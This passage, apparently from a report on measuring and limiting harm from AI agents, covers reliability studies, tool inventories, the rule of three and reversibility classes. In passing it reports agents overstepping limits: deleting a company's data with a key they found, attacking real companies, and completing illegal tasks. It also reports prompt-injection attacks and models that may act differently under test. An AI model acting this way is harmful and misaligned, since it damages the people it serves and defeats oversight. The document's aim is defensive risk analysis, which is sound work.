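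Nagaraj and Lee found a smaller difference in a simulation of 500,000 customer-service sessions, 3% of them under attack. An attack raised the probability of a harmful financial action at each step from 0.4% to 18%, cut the recovered share from 85% to 25%, and multiplied the blast radius by 2.5. Multiplying the averages gives a loss of $838 per session, but the true average was 2.1 times as high, at $1,775. Attacks occurred in 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

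Overlooking unused permissions causes a related error. The agent may need only one system for its usual work, so a company that relies on the agent's activity logs would put the blast radius at 1. Banks count part of each undrawn credit line as exposure, and Nagaraj and Lee propose a similar "capability conversion factor" for agents. If an attacker would use half of the nine unused systems, the blast radius would be 1 + 0.5 × 9, or 5.5. This factor is also hard to estimate, so it is safer to count every system the password opens.

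### Expected shortfall

Even a correct average can hide the losses that matter most. Suppose a company has these results from 10,000 tasks:

| Number of tasks | Loss on each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 9,600 | $0 | $0 |
| 300 | $100 | $30,000 |
| 99 | $200 | $19,800 |
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The average loss is about 15 dollars, which is less than the gain of 20. Two-thirds of that loss comes from a single task. If the company had stopped before that task, it would have calculated an average loss of about 5 dollars.

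Value at risk, a common measure of large losses, is the loss that a chosen share of tasks does not exceed. Here the 99% value at risk is 100 dollars, because 9,900 of the 10,000 tasks lost that much or less. It would still be 100 dollars if the worst loss were a million dollars, because value at risk does not depend on how much the remaining 1% of tasks lost.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in that remaining part. At the 99% level, the company averages its worst 100 tasks:

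(99 × 200 + 100,000) / 100 = 1,198 dollars.

If the worst loss were a million dollars, the expected shortfall would rise to 10,198 dollars. Nagaraj and Lee base their limits on expected shortfall for this reason. In their simulation, adding human review and better recovery eventually brought the 99% value at risk below the company's limit of 2,500 dollars, so a manager who looked only at that measure would have approved the agent. But the expected shortfall levelled off above the limit because some payments were large and impossible to reverse.

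Expected shortfall depends on the chosen level. In the earlier example with ten systems, 1 task in 5,000 loses 500,000 dollars and the others lose nothing. At the 99% level, the expected shortfall is 0.0002 / 0.01 × 500,000, or 10,000 dollars, because most of the worst 1% of tasks lose nothing. At the 99.99% level, it is the full 500,000 dollars. The 99% level that works for ordinary business losses is too low for harm this rare.

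Expected shortfall can't reveal a loss that has never occurred and that nobody has thought to include. A company with a short record therefore has to add imagined cases to its table, such as the deletion of every system within reach, and estimate how often each would happen.

### Why a reserve does not offset irreversible harm

Banks allow for expected losses in the interest they charge and hold capital against larger ones. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing similar works for agents, because holding capital works only under three conditions that harm caused by agents does not meet.

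Losses on loans are all in money, so a bank can add them up and hold one reserve against the total. An agent might expose a customer's records, misdirect a payment and break a regulation in a single session, and deciding how much each harm counts relative to the others is a value judgement. Combining them into a single expected-harm figure also implies that a large enough gain could justify any of them, while a company may want to rule some out regardless of the gain.

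A dollar of capital covers a dollar of loss wherever it occurs, but the controls that limit an agent's harm are less interchangeable. Hours of human review can't restore a deleted database, for example. Each unit of a control that a company adds also reduces risk by less than the one before. In one simulation, the first unit of human review reduced the 99% value at risk by $4,056 and the last by $589.

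A reserve can replace money that a bank loses, but it can't undo a data leak or retrieve a payment that the recipient is free to keep. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a company has to make such actions impossible in advance. The section on limiting access examines their proof.

Their argument that money cannot undo harm is convincing, but a company with a reserve can still compensate its customers and stay in business. Courts regularly put a price on injuries that nobody can reverse. But the reserve does not make the harm smaller or less likely. If the company in the example set aside $500,000, its expected harm would still be $100 per task.

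Nagaraj and Lee stress that all their numbers are illustrative. They chose plausible values to show how the variables interact, and they describe estimating the real values as the central unsolved problem. Their factor of 2.1, for instance, depends on how often attacks occur and what they change, which is why the simpler example above produced nearly twelve. The formula is more reliable for comparing two ways of setting up the same agent than for predicting the losses from either.

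### An inventory of the agent's tools

A company can establish much of the blast radius by listing the agent's tools and what each can reach. A classification from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can help. Stein applied it to tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents, which developers publish in small programs called MCP servers. Stein collected 73,338 possible servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and a directory called Smithery, then used a language model to remove entries that were not working servers or did not clearly describe their tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

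The model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that only reason about it, and those that act on something outside the agent. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Of all the tools, 50.6% read, 13.4% reason and 36.0% act. When tools are weighted by downloads, the share that act rises to 64.8%, while 31.7% read and 3.3% reason.

As described earlier, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. The rise was steeper among tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads included the ability to act. The number of servers that can make payments increased from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

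The download figures cover only about a fifth of the servers, and Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so the figures are an unreliable guide to what agents do. This matters less for an inventory, because an agent can call an installed tool even if it never has.

For the agent that merges customer records, the inventory might look like this:

| Tool | Type | What it can reach |
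|---|---|---|
| Search customer records | Reads | Customer database |
| Compare two records | Reasons | Nothing outside the agent |
| Merge two records | Acts, narrow purpose | Two customer records per call |
| Run any database command | Acts, general purpose | All ten systems the password opens |
| Send an email | Acts, narrow purpose | Anyone with an email address |

Most of the possible damage comes from the general-purpose database tool, which the agent does not need if the merge tool works. The company also has to consider the tools in combination, because a tool's risk depends on more than its type. Searching customer records is harmless by itself, but an agent that also has the email tool can send those records to a stranger.

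Nagaraj and Lee recommend a register that also records how many steps each agent takes between human checks, how far the company can reverse the agent's actions, and which controls are in place. They would use it to decide how closely to supervise each agent. An agent that makes irreversible payments would need stricter controls than one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model.

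The list also has to include any passwords and keys stored where the agent can read them. An inventory of the tools PocketOS gave its agent would not have included the key the agent used. Even if Crane had listed that key, he would have recorded the wrong permissions for it, so someone has to check with the provider what each key permits.

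## Estimating how often an agent will do serious harm

A company can use an inventory of an agent's tools to work out how much damage is possible, but it also has to estimate how often that damage will happen. Developers usually publish a success rate, which is the share of test tasks an agent completes rather than how often it causes damage.

Suppose two agents each complete 9,900 of 10,000 record merges. The first agent leaves the duplicates in place in all 100 of its failures. The second does so in 99 failures and deletes the customer database in one. Both have a success rate of 99%, but the second deletes the database in 1 of 10,000 merges, which is ten times the break-even rate of 1 in 100,000.

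An agent can also complete a task successfully while doing something dangerous. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check. If the caller is the real customer, no harm results, and a test that looks only at the final booking would record a success, even though skipping the check could let an impostor through.

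### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, released the first version of their study in February 2026 and later published it at ICML, a machine learning conference. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
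| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether the actions come in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost and time stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change |
| | Wording | Accuracy when the instructions are reworded |
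| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on tasks that succeed |
| | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and outcome, subtracted from 1 |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

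Outcome consistency depends on p̂, the share of runs of a task that succeed:

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

The researchers average this over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes out of five give (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, and three give 0.04. An error in this formula in the first version of the study reduced the score to 0 for any task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the latest results, explains the correction. With the correction, the 15 agents' scores for outcome consistency range from 0.55 to 0.87.

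For harm severity, a language model grades each violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Only the worst violation in each task counts:

harm severity = 1 − average weight among tasks with a violation

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity)

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20 of 1,000 tasks, with 19 medium violations and one high. Compliance is 0.98, the average weight is 0.525, and the safety score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.525, or 0.9895. If the high violation had been medium, the score would have been 0.99. The scores barely differ because a high violation counts only four times as much as a low one, whereas the worst failure in the customer database example cost 4,000 times as much as a small one. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that averaging doesn't hide rare, severe harm, but the safety score can also hide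 it because it averages over violations.

The study used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent handles simulated customer service requests, such as refunds and booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

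The first version covered 14 models released over 18 months, and the later one covered 15 over 24 months. In both, reliability had improved much less than accuracy. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Newer models were moderately more reliable on τ-bench but barely more reliable on GAIA.

The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench than earlier ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. But agents remained poor at recognising which tasks they would fail. Discrimination scores on the tracker range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than chance, so a company can't rely on an agent to hand over the tasks it is about to get wrong.

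### Criticism of the study

A review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, strongly recommended the paper's first version but questioned its measurements. The overall score weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, although their importance depends on the use. If some metrics are correlated, the score may count the same property twice. Both benchmarks are general-purpose, so they reveal little about fields such as medicine. The confidence figures come from asking the model how sure it is. The grades for severity of harm depend on a language model's judgement, which the study did not fully assess.

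The overall reliability score is also hard to interpret, because a high score does not mean that an agent rarely fails. For GAIA alone, Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists two agents with a reliability of 0.82, one with an accuracy of 25.7% and the other with 76.2%. The researchers designed the score this way to separate reliability from ability. The score also had less room to rise than accuracy did, because many of the agents were already close to the maximum for robustness.

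In *New Paper*, a blog post about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list ways they could be wrong. One is that reliability may be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. They doubt it will, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last. Another is that reliability may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They think this would take an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes autonomous work. At 99.999%, an agent fails once in 100,000 tasks, which would match the example company's break-even rate if every failure were serious.

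The study is too small to show whether any agent meets that standard. An agent that destroys a database once in 10,000 tasks would almost certainly not destroy one in the study's 130 runs (26 tasks, five times each).

### The rule of three

A simple calculation gives the highest rate of harm that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record. If an agent does serious harm in a fraction p of tasks, the chance of no harm in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

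(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

If an agent does no serious harm in 130 runs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 3/130, or about 2.3%, on its rate of serious harm. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the runs can't show that.

For a company that carries out 12,500 tasks a year, the rule gives these requirements:

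| Upper limit on the rate of serious harm | Clean runs needed | Time at 12,500 tasks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 24 years |

Running the tests faster helps, but at $1 each, 300,000 runs would cost more than the $250,000 the company gains from the agent in a year. The company would also need a realistic copy of its systems that it could restore after every run. A single serious failure would raise the number of runs needed to about 474,000.

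Limits on the harm rate per action are even harder to check. The previous section's example needed a rate of one in 10 million, which would take 30 million actions without harm to establish. At 200 actions per task, that is 150,000 tasks.

Testing is much better at showing that an agent is unsafe than that it is safe. If an agent did serious harm in only 1 in 100,000 tasks, the chance of seeing that harm at least once in 300 runs would be about 0.3%. A company that sees one serious failure in 300 runs therefore has good reason to reject the agent. If it sees none, it has learned only that the rate is probably below 1 in 100.

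All of these figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's future work. Repeating the same tasks violates that assumption. Suppose a company gets its 300,000 runs by repeating 1,000 tasks 300 times each, and the agent deletes data only in one unusual kind of task that makes up 1 in 10,000 of its real work. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 tasks is of that kind, in which case no number of repeats will reveal the problem.

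### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a piece of flight software meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 340 years on a thousand computers running in parallel.

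Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined whether any statistical method could establish very low failure rates without an impractical amount of testing. One method tracks how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, then extends the trend. They found that this still requires too much testing. Another method has separate teams write several versions of a program, so that a majority can outvote a faulty one. The calculated reliability then depends on the versions failing independently, and showing that they do at such low failure rates would also take too much testing.

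Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine evidence with earlier beliefs. If someone starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees a system run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again is only about 50%. For separate tasks, if every failure rate is equally likely at the start, the chance of m more clean tasks after n clean ones is

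(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After a clean first year of 12,500 tasks, the company would have a 50% chance of a clean second year and only a 9% chance of ten more clean years. A manager who is much more confident than this needs other reasons, such as knowledge of how the system works. Engineers can look for such reasons in a conventional program's design, but nobody can yet predict a language model's actions from its parameters.

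An office agent's failure rate doesn't need to be nearly as low as an aircraft's, and a developer can run thousands of copies of the agent at once. Anthropic's review of its security tests covered 141,006 runs, nearly half the number needed under the rule of three to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. For large developers, doing enough runs may therefore be less of a problem than making them resemble real use.

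### Tests that count harmful actions

Some researchers measure dangerous behaviour directly. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. The rate per run was therefore about 8%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 15%. Counting affected runs is better than dividing the 19 actions by 122, which would give almost 16%, because an agent that has taken one unsanctioned action in a run may be more likely to take another.

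That rate is thousands of times higher than 1 in 100,000, but the two aren't directly comparable because an unsanctioned action doesn't necessarily cause serious harm. The institute also had the safety classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's input and output, switched off. A company using the public version of a model would normally have them, so the result is better evidence of what the model may do when those safeguards fail.

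In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested how well models respond to danger during ordinary work. They took 157 existing records of agents using tools, none involving an attacker, and cut each off where the next action could do harm. They then changed one feature at a time, such as how many people the action would affect or whether anyone could reverse it, to produce 1,249 test items. In one example, an agent has to schedule a computer's shutdown, and the computer turns out to be running either video-editing software or an intensive-care monitor. Each of 20 models had to write its next thought and action, which a panel of language models judged.

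The results depended on whether the agent could carry out the request safely:

| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way existed | Unsafe actions when none existed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| General open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

When there was no safe way to do what the user had asked, the frontier models (the most capable commercial ones) most often proposed an alternative, while the open-weight models (those that anyone can download) more often did as asked.

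Oversight had a particularly large effect. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. This could happen even if the models behaved the same way, because a command that is safe when a person must confirm it can be unsafe when it runs immediately. A company that tests an agent with a confirmation step and later removes the step can't rely on the earlier results.

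AURA-Eval can't provide a rate of harm for everyday use, because every item contains a risk by design. A company would also have to know how often such situations arise. If 1 task in 1,000 has no safe solution and the agent acts unsafely in 30% of those, the overall rate of unsafe action from this cause is 3 in 10,000. If only 1 task in 100,000 has no safe solution, the rate is 3 in a million.

The test also stops after one action, which the model describes but does not carry out, so it misses later corrections and damage that builds up over many steps. Language models helped to build and check the items and score the answers. Shang and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements, but left answers on which the panel had no majority out of their main results. The judges received a description of the intended risk and assessed only whether the action avoided it, so an action that caused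 some other harm could still count as safe.

In *ANCHOR*, Song and Qi (2026) studied deliberate misuse. They turned public US court cases into illegal tasks and had an automated auditor play a malicious user who keeps trying after a refusal. The eight models they tested often refused when asked directly, but all eventually complied when the user persisted, and they frequently did more than the user had requested. Other language models rated the results for harm and risk on a scale of 0 to 100, with averages ranging from 65.3 to 82.8.

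A language model simulated the email, databases and cloud services that the agents used, so the agents' plans might have failed against real systems. The large financial losses in the results are the judges' projections. Song and Qi checked 30 of the 836 tasks by hand and found that 26 kept the illegal intent of the original case, while the other four would still have helped someone commit the crime. The study is strong evidence that an agent's refusal of one direct request is a poor predictor of what a determined user can achieve, but it provides no evidence about how often an agent makes mistakes when working for an honest user.

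### From the test to real use

Reliability engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet fit agents. People may disagree about what counts as a failure, nobody can list all the requests and web pages an agent will encounter, and its working conditions keep changing. A failure rate measured accurately in a test can therefore differ from the rate a company sees when it uses the agent.

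Even small changes to a task can lower an agent's accuracy. The tracker's robustness scores for wording range from 0.76 to 0.96, so the weakest agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy when the researchers rephrased the same instructions. A company's own databases, permissions and half-finished projects are likely to differ from a benchmark far more than rephrased instructions do.

Models may also recognise a test. When the Princeton researchers examined their GAIA runs, they found that file paths visible to the agent contained the benchmark's name. The correct answers were in a folder the agent could read, and in many cases agents visited websites that had copies of them. The researchers blocked these routes and published new results. These agents used the clues to find answers, but a model could use similar clues to behave more carefully than it would in real use. A model can also mistake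 a real target for a simulated one, as in Anthropic's security tests, where models attacked real companies after being told that they were in a simulation.

A new version of a model makes the old record less useful. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable, so a company can't assume that an upgrade is at least as safe. If it changes models every three months and restarts the count each time, each model will complete only about 3,125 tasks. Even with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate will never fall below about 1 in 1,000.

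Attackers also undermine the calculation by looking for inputs that cause failures. Suppose one message in a million would make an agent delete a database. A random sample of 300,000 messages has a 74% chance of not including it, but an attacker who finds the message can send it every day. Neither the Princeton study nor AURA-Eval covers such attacks, so their results are best read as estimates of how often agents fail without attackers.

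### Extrapolating from the worst cases in a sample

Since nobody can test every request an agent will receive, researchers have looked for ways to learn about rare harm from common near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates, for each test prompt, the probability that the model will respond in a specified harmful way. That probability may be one in a million, so the harm never appears in the test, but the estimate still measures how close the model came to responding that way.

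The forecast uses only the prompts with the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict rare floods from ordinary flood records, describes how the largest value in a sample tends to grow as the sample gets bigger. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability grows in a regular pattern. If it is written as 10^−k, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies k by roughly the same fraction. Suppose tests show that k falls from 9 to 6 between 100 and 1,000 prompts, a factor of two-thirds. Extending the pattern gives:

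| Number of prompts | Highest probability of harm for any one prompt | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who saw no harm in 1,000 prompts would learn from this that at least one in a million users is likely to send a dangerous prompt. The rule of three would only show that the average rate is probably below 1 in 333. In the researchers' tests, which included help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions, the method could forecast behaviour for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had sampled.

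The method assumes that the pattern continues beyond the sample and that real prompts come from the same population as the test prompts. The second assumption fails if users change or an attacker chooses the prompts. Developers also have to decide in advance which behaviour to look for, and a list written before the PocketOS deletion might not have included an agent searching unrelated files for a key.

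The probability of harm is harder to estimate in long tasks. A developer can calculate the probability of a particular short response from the model's output probabilities, even if it is one in a billion. But the probability that an agent will delete a database at step 150 also depends on everything the tools return before then, so estimating it usually requires running the whole task, again too many times to be practical.

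### Bounding harm with a Bayesian model

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating the risk of each action just before the agent takes it. A separate program would use the evidence to assign probabilities to many hypotheses about the situation, and would block the action if the risk was too high.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a storage volume, and the program considers two hypotheses:

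| Hypothesis | Probability | Chance of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volume holds only test data | 95% | 0.1% | 0.00095 |
| The volume also holds the live database | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |

Adding the products gives an average risk of about 4.6%. A company that blocks actions with a risk above 10% would allow the deletion. Bengio and colleagues instead use the chance of harm under the hypothesis with the largest product. Here that is 90%, so the program would block the deletion. They prove that this cautious estimate will be at least as high as the true risk if there is enough independent data and the true hypothesis is among those considered.

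An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its own actions affect what it sees next. For that case there is a weaker bound. Let w be the probability that the program gave to the true hypothesis before seeing any evidence. The chance that this probability ever falls below δ × w is at most δ. It follows that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true risk ≤ largest product / (δ × w).

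With δ at 5% and w at 50%, the bound in the example is 0.045 / 0.025, or 1.8, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. Showing that the risk of an action was below 1 in 100,000 would require the largest product to be below 1 in 4 million. In practice, nobody knows w either.

Bengio and colleagues tested their approach on a toy problem in which some choices set off an explosion and a computer can work out the probability of every hypothesis. No one can do that calculation for a company's systems. Someone would also have to define harm precisely enough for a program to recognise it, and the hypotheses would have to include the dangerous possibility. At PocketOS, they would have had to include the possibility that the key the agent found could delete the company's data.

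## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

A company that can't measure how often its agent will destroy records can still find out whether it could get them back. In the earlier example with ten systems, the expected harm was 100 dollars per task because the company recovered 60% of the damage. With the other figures unchanged, the formula reduces to

EH = 250 × (1 − ψ) dollars

so a gain of 20 dollars covers the expected harm once ψ, the recovered share, reaches 92%. Whether a company can recover that much depends on what the agent did.

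### The three conditions for exact restoration

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the person responsible must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose an agent puts the wrong prices on a company's website. The company has a copy of the old page and can restore it in a minute, so the change meets the first two conditions. If a customer placed an order during that minute, the change fails the third condition, because restoring the page does not cancel the order.

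The first two conditions failed at PocketOS because the backups disappeared with the data and Crane had no recent copy he could restore himself.

### The five classes

Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading rows from a database | Act |
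| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Saving a set of code changes in Git, a version-control system | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table, since deleting it can leave an empty internal table behind | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that contains a draft | Ask every time |
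| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Emailing an outsider | Never act without explicit permission |

R3 also covers changes to passwords and access rights. If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class. An action the system does not recognise counts as R4. The classes don't cover tool malfunctions.

The same kind of action can fall into different classes. Editing a private file is R1 if the company has confirmed that it saved a copy first, and R4 otherwise. A payment is R2 if the company has a right to cancel it for a fixed fee, R3 if the recipient or a bank has to agree to return the money, and R4 if a thief has already moved the money. The company has to classify a payment before making it, so it should assume R3 or worse unless it has a guaranteed right to cancel.

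An email to an outsider is R4 even if the sender can delete the stored message, because the recipient may already have read it. Waghmare and Sufi also rate a general tool for changing a database as R4. A deletion made with that tool can move to R1 if the company saves the affected rows beforehand, can restore them, and knows the deletion will not trigger anything else, such as a message to a customer. The PocketOS deletion turned out to be R3 because recovery depended on Railway.

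Both R3 and R4 actions are irreversible for the person responsible, because that person can't undo them with their own means and authority.

### The evidence for the labels

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They rated 62.1% as R0 (changes nothing) and 21.5% as R4 (irreversible). More than half of the 203 tools that change something are R4. Irreversible tools made up a much smaller share of actual use, at 0.8% of tool calls in the data described in the section on human approval.

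Developers can already attach hints to an MCP tool, such as whether it only reads data or can destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own labels for 481 tools with classes derived from the tools' hints, and the two differed for 118 tools. The hints can't express compensation, so no tool can be classed as R2 from its hints alone. If a company relied on the hints, the approval rule would change for 61 tools. Of these, 20 would run without the approval that the labels require, and 41 would need approval that the labels do not require.

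It isn't clear that the labels are more accurate than the hints. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, and only 75 of those ratings matched the draft labels. Most of the others were higher, which could mean that the draft labels are too lenient. The worst disagreement was over R1. Of the 31 tools with that draft label, Sufi kept one in R1 and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Errors in R1 matter most because the suggested policy lets an agent use R1 tools without asking. But we can't tell from the review which labels are right, because Sufi is a coauthor and 139 of the ratings were AI proposals that Sufi approved in batches.

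Waghmare and Sufi also tested the classes on 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where their rules would have paused it for approval. Of these runs, 949 contained planted hostile instructions. The attack succeeded in 47, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those. A simple rule requiring approval for anything that writes data would have paused 18 of the 29 actions. Their "session guard" would have paused all 29. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

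All 11 extra cases depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. This is reasonable, since an agent can put stolen data in the web address it requests. When Waghmare and Sufi instead counted such visits as ordinary reading, the score fell back to 18.

The guard did not reduce approval requests. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have paused the agent 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule, or about 1.6 times per run with either. A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, or whether a person would have approved the harmful action.

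### Snapshots

The simplest way to undo an action is to copy everything beforehand and restore the copy if something goes wrong. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a system that copies an agent's working folder before each command that might change it. The system restored the folder in all 20 tests with commands that failed. Copying 250 megabytes added 1.8 seconds to a command that normally took 4.7. Yan reports the added time as 14.5%, but 1.8 seconds is nearly 40% of 4.7.

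The system restores the folder only if the command reports an error. A command that deletes the wrong files usually reports success, so the system discards its copy of the folder.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent decide when to return to an earlier step. At every step, the system saves the files and the text that the agent has read. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier step, and the system restores the files and text from that step and adds a note about what went wrong. In one test, an agent repairing a software library ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files that it had been told to preserve. The agent went back to the step before that run, kept its repairs and ran the program correctly.

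Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which an agent had failed repeatedly and continued each one with and without this function. The agent finished 30% of the tasks with it and 8% without it. On their full set of 82 engineering tasks, the success rate rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. These rates measure how often the agent finished the work after a setback, so a company can't use them to estimate the share of damage it could recover. The test program also told the agent after each attempt which requirement it had failed, whereas an office agent that has merged the wrong customers' records may get no such message.

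A snapshot can restore only what it contains. AgentRewind covers the files in the working folder, so it can't reverse network requests or changes to outside services. In *Returning to Development States* (2026), agents resumed a task whose progress was stored in a database outside the source code. They completed it in four of five attempts when a full snapshot of the machine was restored, and in none of five when only the source code was. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), some agent systems undo file edits but don't roll back the programs running in the agent's sandbox. A program that has already loaded a faulty settings file may keep using those settings after the company restores the file.

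Restoring a snapshot can also destroy good work. Suppose an agent changes one paragraph of a contract at nine o'clock, a colleague corrects another paragraph at ten, and the company discovers the agent's mistake at eleven. Putting back the nine o'clock copy removes both changes. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of restoring a file in such cases:

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Merge the versions |
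|---|---|---|---|
| No further changes | File restored | File restored | File restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept | Nothing restored, colleague's work kept |

Each result was the same for all four test files. Where the table shows that nothing was restored, a person has to sort out the two changes. Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a database, where deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that compared only the states before and after would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

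### Transactions with rollback

Databases can group several changes into a transaction. Until the program commits the transaction, which makes the changes permanent, it can cancel them all with a rollback. If an agent merges 50 pairs of customer records in one transaction and a check finds that the number of records has fallen by 500 instead of 50, the company can roll back the whole batch before anyone else sees it.

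A rollback cannot undo a change that has already been committed. The database tool in Waghmare and Sufi's study commits each change before it returns a result to the agent, so a rollback command sent afterwards had no open transaction to cancel. A company therefore has to check how its agent's tool uses transactions, since a database that supports rollback offers no protection if the tool commits every change immediately.

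*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task. The agent works on a provisional copy of the files, and Cordon holds back messages and other outside actions. At the end, Cordon checks all the changes together and either applies or discards them. In tests of five scripted failures, run three times each, work could continue after Cordon's rollback in all 15 trials. It could not continue in any trial with Git's restore command, which left behind new files that Git was not tracking. A more thorough combination of Git commands passed 12 of 15 trials and failed where the agent had changed a file's permissions.

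No language model took part in those trials, so they show that the rollback works, but not that Cordon would notice a mistake. Chen and colleagues tested detection on 45 risky tasks. Cordon stopped the harmful action in every task, while an unprotected agent completed all 45. But Chen and colleagues had designed the tasks around the kinds of harm Cordon looks for. Cordon also can't cover tools whose effects it can't observe.

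### Compensating actions

When a company can't restore the earlier state, it may be able to make up for the action with another, such as cancelling a booking or refunding a customer. Database researchers proposed this method, called a saga, in 1987 for jobs too long for one transaction. Each step has a matching reversal. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

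*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) describes a system that logs every tool call and runs the matching reversals, last step first, when the agent can't continue. In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed and the agent then had to cancel the other two. It did so in two of three runs with RAC and in none without it. With a more advanced model, however, RAC also failed in all three runs. Three runs are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that a better model does not guarantee better recovery.

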